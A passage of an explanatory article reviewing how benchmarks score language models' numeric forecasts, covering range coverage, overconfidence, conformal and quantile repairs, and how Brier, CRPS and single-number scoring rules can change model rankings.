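Several models also had poor log interval scores on questions with answers between 0 and 1. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest that models have difficulty reasoning about proportions, but the log scale may be partly responsible. A forecast of 0.5% for a rate that turns out to be 0.1% is off by a factor of five, although most users would call it close.

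More reasoning usually improved scores. The table gives results at low, medium and high reasoning effort for models that had background information but no search tool. Gemini 3 Pro has no medium setting.

| Model | Coverage (%) | Log interval score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1, 78.4, 76.0 | 7.43, 6.97, 7.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4, 69.7, 72.6 | 7.45, 7.05, 6.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9, 71.4, 72.7 | 8.35, 8.12, 7.80 |
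| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1, 65.0 | 8.62, 8.29 |

Opus 4.5's coverage rose by 7 points, while GPT-5.1's changes are small enough to be due to chance. The search tool helped weaker models such as DeepSeek v3.2 most. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 had lower coverage with the tool than at any effort level in the table.

Models scored much better when the prompt named a confidence level. Without one, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and its log interval score worsened from 7.32 to 11.44. Opus 4.6 showed a similar drop. Models also gave wider ranges when asked for 95% confidence instead of 80% or 90%, but not wide enough, so their coverage fell furthest short of the requested level at 95%.

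The ranges tended to be wider where the models' errors were larger, which suggests that the models partly adjust their ranges to a question's difficulty. But the analysis divides both width and error by the true value, so an unexpectedly small outcome inflates both. That would produce some of the pattern even if a model gave every question a range of the same width.

### Ranges that ignore the confidence level

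Small models can fail to adjust their ranges to the requested confidence level. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Overconfident* with FermiEval, a set of estimation problems from school science competitions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Answers are powers of ten, and models give a range of whole-number exponents.

Across several small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, ranges stated at 99% confidence contained the answer about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the prompt requested 90% confidence, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. The shortfall is more striking because rounding to whole exponents should make a calibrated model's ranges contain the answer more often than requested. However, the competition's answers are estimates, so some misses may be due to errors in the answer key.

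Epstein and colleagues repaired the coverage with conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to adjust new ranges. For 90% ranges, it works as follows:

1. Collect the model's ranges on 500 separate questions with known answers.
2. Measure how far each answer fell outside its range, counting answers inside as negative distances.
3. Sort these distances and take the 451st smallest.
4. Extend both ends of every new range by that amount.

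The method brought coverage close to the requested level for every model. The average interval score, on the scale of exponents, improved by 25% at 90% confidence, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. The method guarantees coverage only if the new questions resemble the old ones, which is less likely for news than for competition problems. It also widens every range by the same amount, so it can't teach a model which questions are more uncertain.

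Another repair replaced the stated range with one based on the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini gave to each possible exponent as the first token of its answer. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three confidence levels, so the token probabilities implied more uncertainty than the stated ranges did. But at 90% confidence the interval score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3, because the penalty for wider intervals outweighed the benefit of fewer misses. The score improved at the two higher levels, where misses carry larger penalties.

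Epstein and colleagues propose that the overconfidence comes from a "perception tunnel", in which the model uses only a random slice of its full distribution each time it answers and gives a range for that slice. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 90% range would cover 59% of outcomes and a 99% range 64%, which is close to the coverage of GPT-4o-mini's ranges. One repair based on this theory is to ask the same question many times and, for a 90% range, take the 5% quantile of the lower ends and the 95% quantile of the upper ends. They prove that this recovers the right range if the theory holds, but they report results only for the other two repairs.

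### Numbers turned into yes/no questions

Models answer ForecastBench questions with probabilities rather than ranges, and their answers are graded with the Brier score. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *ForecastBench* as a benchmark that keeps adding new questions. About half of a model's overall score comes from prediction-market questions. The rest comes from "dataset" questions, which software generates from series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. A typical dataset question is whether a series will be higher on a given date than it is now. Since March 2026 the leaderboard has mainly shown the Brier Index, which, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, converts the Brier score to a scale from 0 to 100%.

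Turning a numeric question into a yes-or-no question makes grading simple and lets the benchmark use one scale for everything, but it discards most of the forecast. Suppose gasoline costs $4.00 today and a model's distribution for next month is centred on $4.00. The probability of a rise is 50% whether the standard deviation is 5 cents or $2, so the Brier score is 0.25 either way, even if the model's range is forty times too wide.

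The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems on the leaderboard are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. In preliminary results for dataset questions alone, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters. The institute warns that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. These results don't show whether the systems' distributions for the underlying numbers are good.

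### The same forecasts under two rules

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, show that the discarded part can reverse the ranking of models. They let AI players compete in Freeciv, an empire-building computer game, and gave 28 language models a written report of the position. The models forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury by stating five quantiles, from 10% to 90%. The researchers graded these forecasts with the CRPS, and answers to matching yes/no questions with the Brier score.

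At the shortest horizon, more capable models had better CRPS values, with a rank correlation of +0.67 between general capability and accuracy. At the longest horizon, the correlation was −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02), so more capable models tended to do worse. On the yes/no questions, the correlation was +0.45. Brier scores calculated from the five stated quantiles also favored the more capable models, so a difference in question format doesn't explain the reversal.

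The problem was in the upper tail. More capable models detected fast growth and raised their 90% quantiles to follow it, then scored badly when the growth ended. Brier loss at a single threshold doesn't measure how far above the outcome a forecast's upper tail extends. Suppose two forecasts both give an 80% chance of 1,000 cases, but one puts the other 20% on 3,000 cases and the other puts it on 300,000. If 1,000 cases occur, both have a Brier loss of 0.04 on "more than 2,000 cases?", but their CRPS values are 80 and 11,960.

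Merrill and colleagues reproduced the reversal in simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention, where the correlation was −0.62. When growth was linear before a similar crash, the correlation was +0.61. The reversal also appeared in US measles records from 1928 to 1962. They tested every usable measles season, whereas they chose their COVID-19, house-price and hyperinflation data because the trend had changed. Influenza, which overshoots less, showed no reversal.

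Forecasts weren't reliably better when a model's output acknowledged a possible crash. Claude Opus 4.6 forecast figures from Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s, using a prompt that identified only the type of data. Its output included the possibility that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but its forecasts still followed the trend. Its median forecasts ended up about seven million times too high.

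The CRPS may make the failure look more common than it is, because a few forecasts that are far too high can dominate a model's average. A log-scale CRPS would still penalize these forecasts, but one 100 times too high would count only twice as much as one 10 times too high. The measured correlations therefore show which models make the largest absolute errors. Those errors matter when planning hospital beds, but the correlations may not describe performance on the typical question.

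Some benchmarks limit the effect of such errors. *Context is Key*, which combines time series with written information, grades forecasts with a scaled version of the CRPS. According to *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026), it caps the score on each instance at 5 so that a few very bad forecasts don't dominate the average. The cap makes rankings steadier, but it would hide much of the failure that Merrill and colleagues found, because all forecasts beyond the cap get the same score.

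### Single answers

*FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a live benchmark, with four levels of difficulty, for AI agents that can search the web. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes the first two levels as choices from a list and the last two as open-ended questions about targets of low and high volatility, respectively. The agent answers an open-ended numeric question with a single number, just as FOReCAst's date questions take a single date, so the grade can't depend on how sure the agent was.

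A similar benchmark, *FutureWorld* (2026), publishes a formula for grading single numbers:

score = max(0, 1 − ((forecast − outcome) / 3σ)²),

where σ is the standard deviation of eight consecutive values of the series, and higher is better. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) Dividing by σ puts different series on one scale and is more forgiving when a series fluctuates a lot.

But the eighth of those values is the outcome itself, so a surprising outcome increases the allowance for error. Suppose a price stays at 100 for seven days and then jumps. An agent that forecast 100 scores 0.11, however large the jump. If the price instead stays at 100, an agent that forecast 125 scores zero. The formula therefore favors predicting no change. Using only values from before the forecast would remove this bias, though the score still wouldn't measure uncertainty.

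### Stated, sampled and internal distributions

A benchmark can obtain a distribution from a model in several ways, which measure different things. The simplest is to have the model state one. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) did this for 178 statistics calculated from public health, salary and company data, such as the average weight of adults with a particular combination of conditions. The models chose a type of distribution and its parameters, and the benchmark used the CRPS to compare the models with a baseline that saw five real data points.

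OpenAI's o4-mini had a CRPS 2.42 times the baseline's on salaries, 1.17 times on health and 1.01 times on company finances. These ratios don't show why a score is poor, but models tended to be underconfident about salaries and overconfident about health and company finances. Asking for quantiles instead of parameters made little difference.

Another way is to run the model repeatedly and treat its answers as samples. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) does this with ten runs per forecast and grades them with the CRPS, because most of the language-model methods it tests produce only single forecasts. This measures how much the answers vary, which may differ from the model's uncertainty about them. If a model gives the same best guess every time, the samples have no spread, even if the model would produce a wide range if prompted for one.

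Sampling is also slow. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) tries to replace it by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B, an older open-weight model, a series of numbers to continue and drew 100 samples of the next value. They then used the pinball loss to train a small network, called a probe, to predict seven quantiles of those samples from the activations.

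The probe's 90% ranges contained about 91% of the samples on synthetic data. On real series from datasets the probe hadn't trained on, they contained 82%, and the ranges from a probe trained only on synthetic series contained 68%. A companion probe for the mean predicted the actual next value about as well as the average of 20 to 25 samples did.

The 91% is a share of the model's own samples, not of real outcomes, so it isn't comparable with QuantSightBench's figures. If the samples are overconfident, an accurate probe reproduces the overconfidence. The method makes a model's sampled distribution easier to obtain, but only a comparison with outcomes can show whether that distribution is reliable. FermiEval made such a comparison for token probabilities and found them less overconfident than stated ranges, though only for one small model.

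### Results since mid-2026

Few results on numeric questions exist for models released since mid-2026. The newest models in QuantSightBench date from early 2026, and later ones may have better coverage. Apart from Metaculus's tournaments, the most relevant results come from Bench to the Future 3, run between June and August 2026 by FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents. It has 2,015 yes/no questions and 371 numeric ones. All of them have already resolved, and agents research them in a frozen copy of the web. Numeric forecasts are graded with the ranked probability score, which depends on both the width of the forecast and its distance from the outcome.

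FutureSearch's best agent scored 0.112 on the yes/no questions and 0.116 overall. If the overall score weights every question equally, its numeric score was about 0.14. A ranked probability score depends on where the bins are, so the higher numeric score doesn't show that it was worse at numeric questions. Comparing the agent with a simple baseline on the same questions would be more informative.

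Other recent work also leaves out numeric distributions. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (November 2026) omits FutureX's two open-ended levels because they don't call for probabilities. On its 126 prediction-market questions, GPT-5.5 was right on only 79% of the forecasts it made with more than 80% confidence, compared with 95% for market prices. This overconfidence on yes/no questions makes overconfidence on numeric questions more plausible, but the paper didn't test for it. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in fall 2026, which would allow a direct test.

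### Why coverage can't identify the cause

These evaluations show that many models give ranges that are too narrow, but this could have many causes. In the simplified calculations earlier, several flawed ways of computing a reward produced 90% ranges that contained 73% to 82% of outcomes. The ranges from QuantSightBench's top models contained 75% to 79%. Any of those flaws could explain this result about equally well, and so could a lack of training in forecasting.

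The prompt a benchmark uses also affects the results. Adding a confidence level to the prompt raised GPT-5.4's coverage by 7 points, about as much as the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5. Changing the prompt involved no training, so a gap of that size between two companies' models is weak evidence about their training.

Merrill and colleagues came closest to isolating a cause by comparing Llama 3.1 before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. On simulated epidemics that ended in a crash, post-training made the CRPS at least ten times worse in 41% of cases for the 70-billion-parameter model and 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model. Some part of post-training therefore contributed to the failure, but post-training combines several methods and many kinds of data, and the comparison doesn't separate them. To find the effect of a scoring rule,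 someone would have to train copies of one model with different rewards and test each on the same numeric questions.
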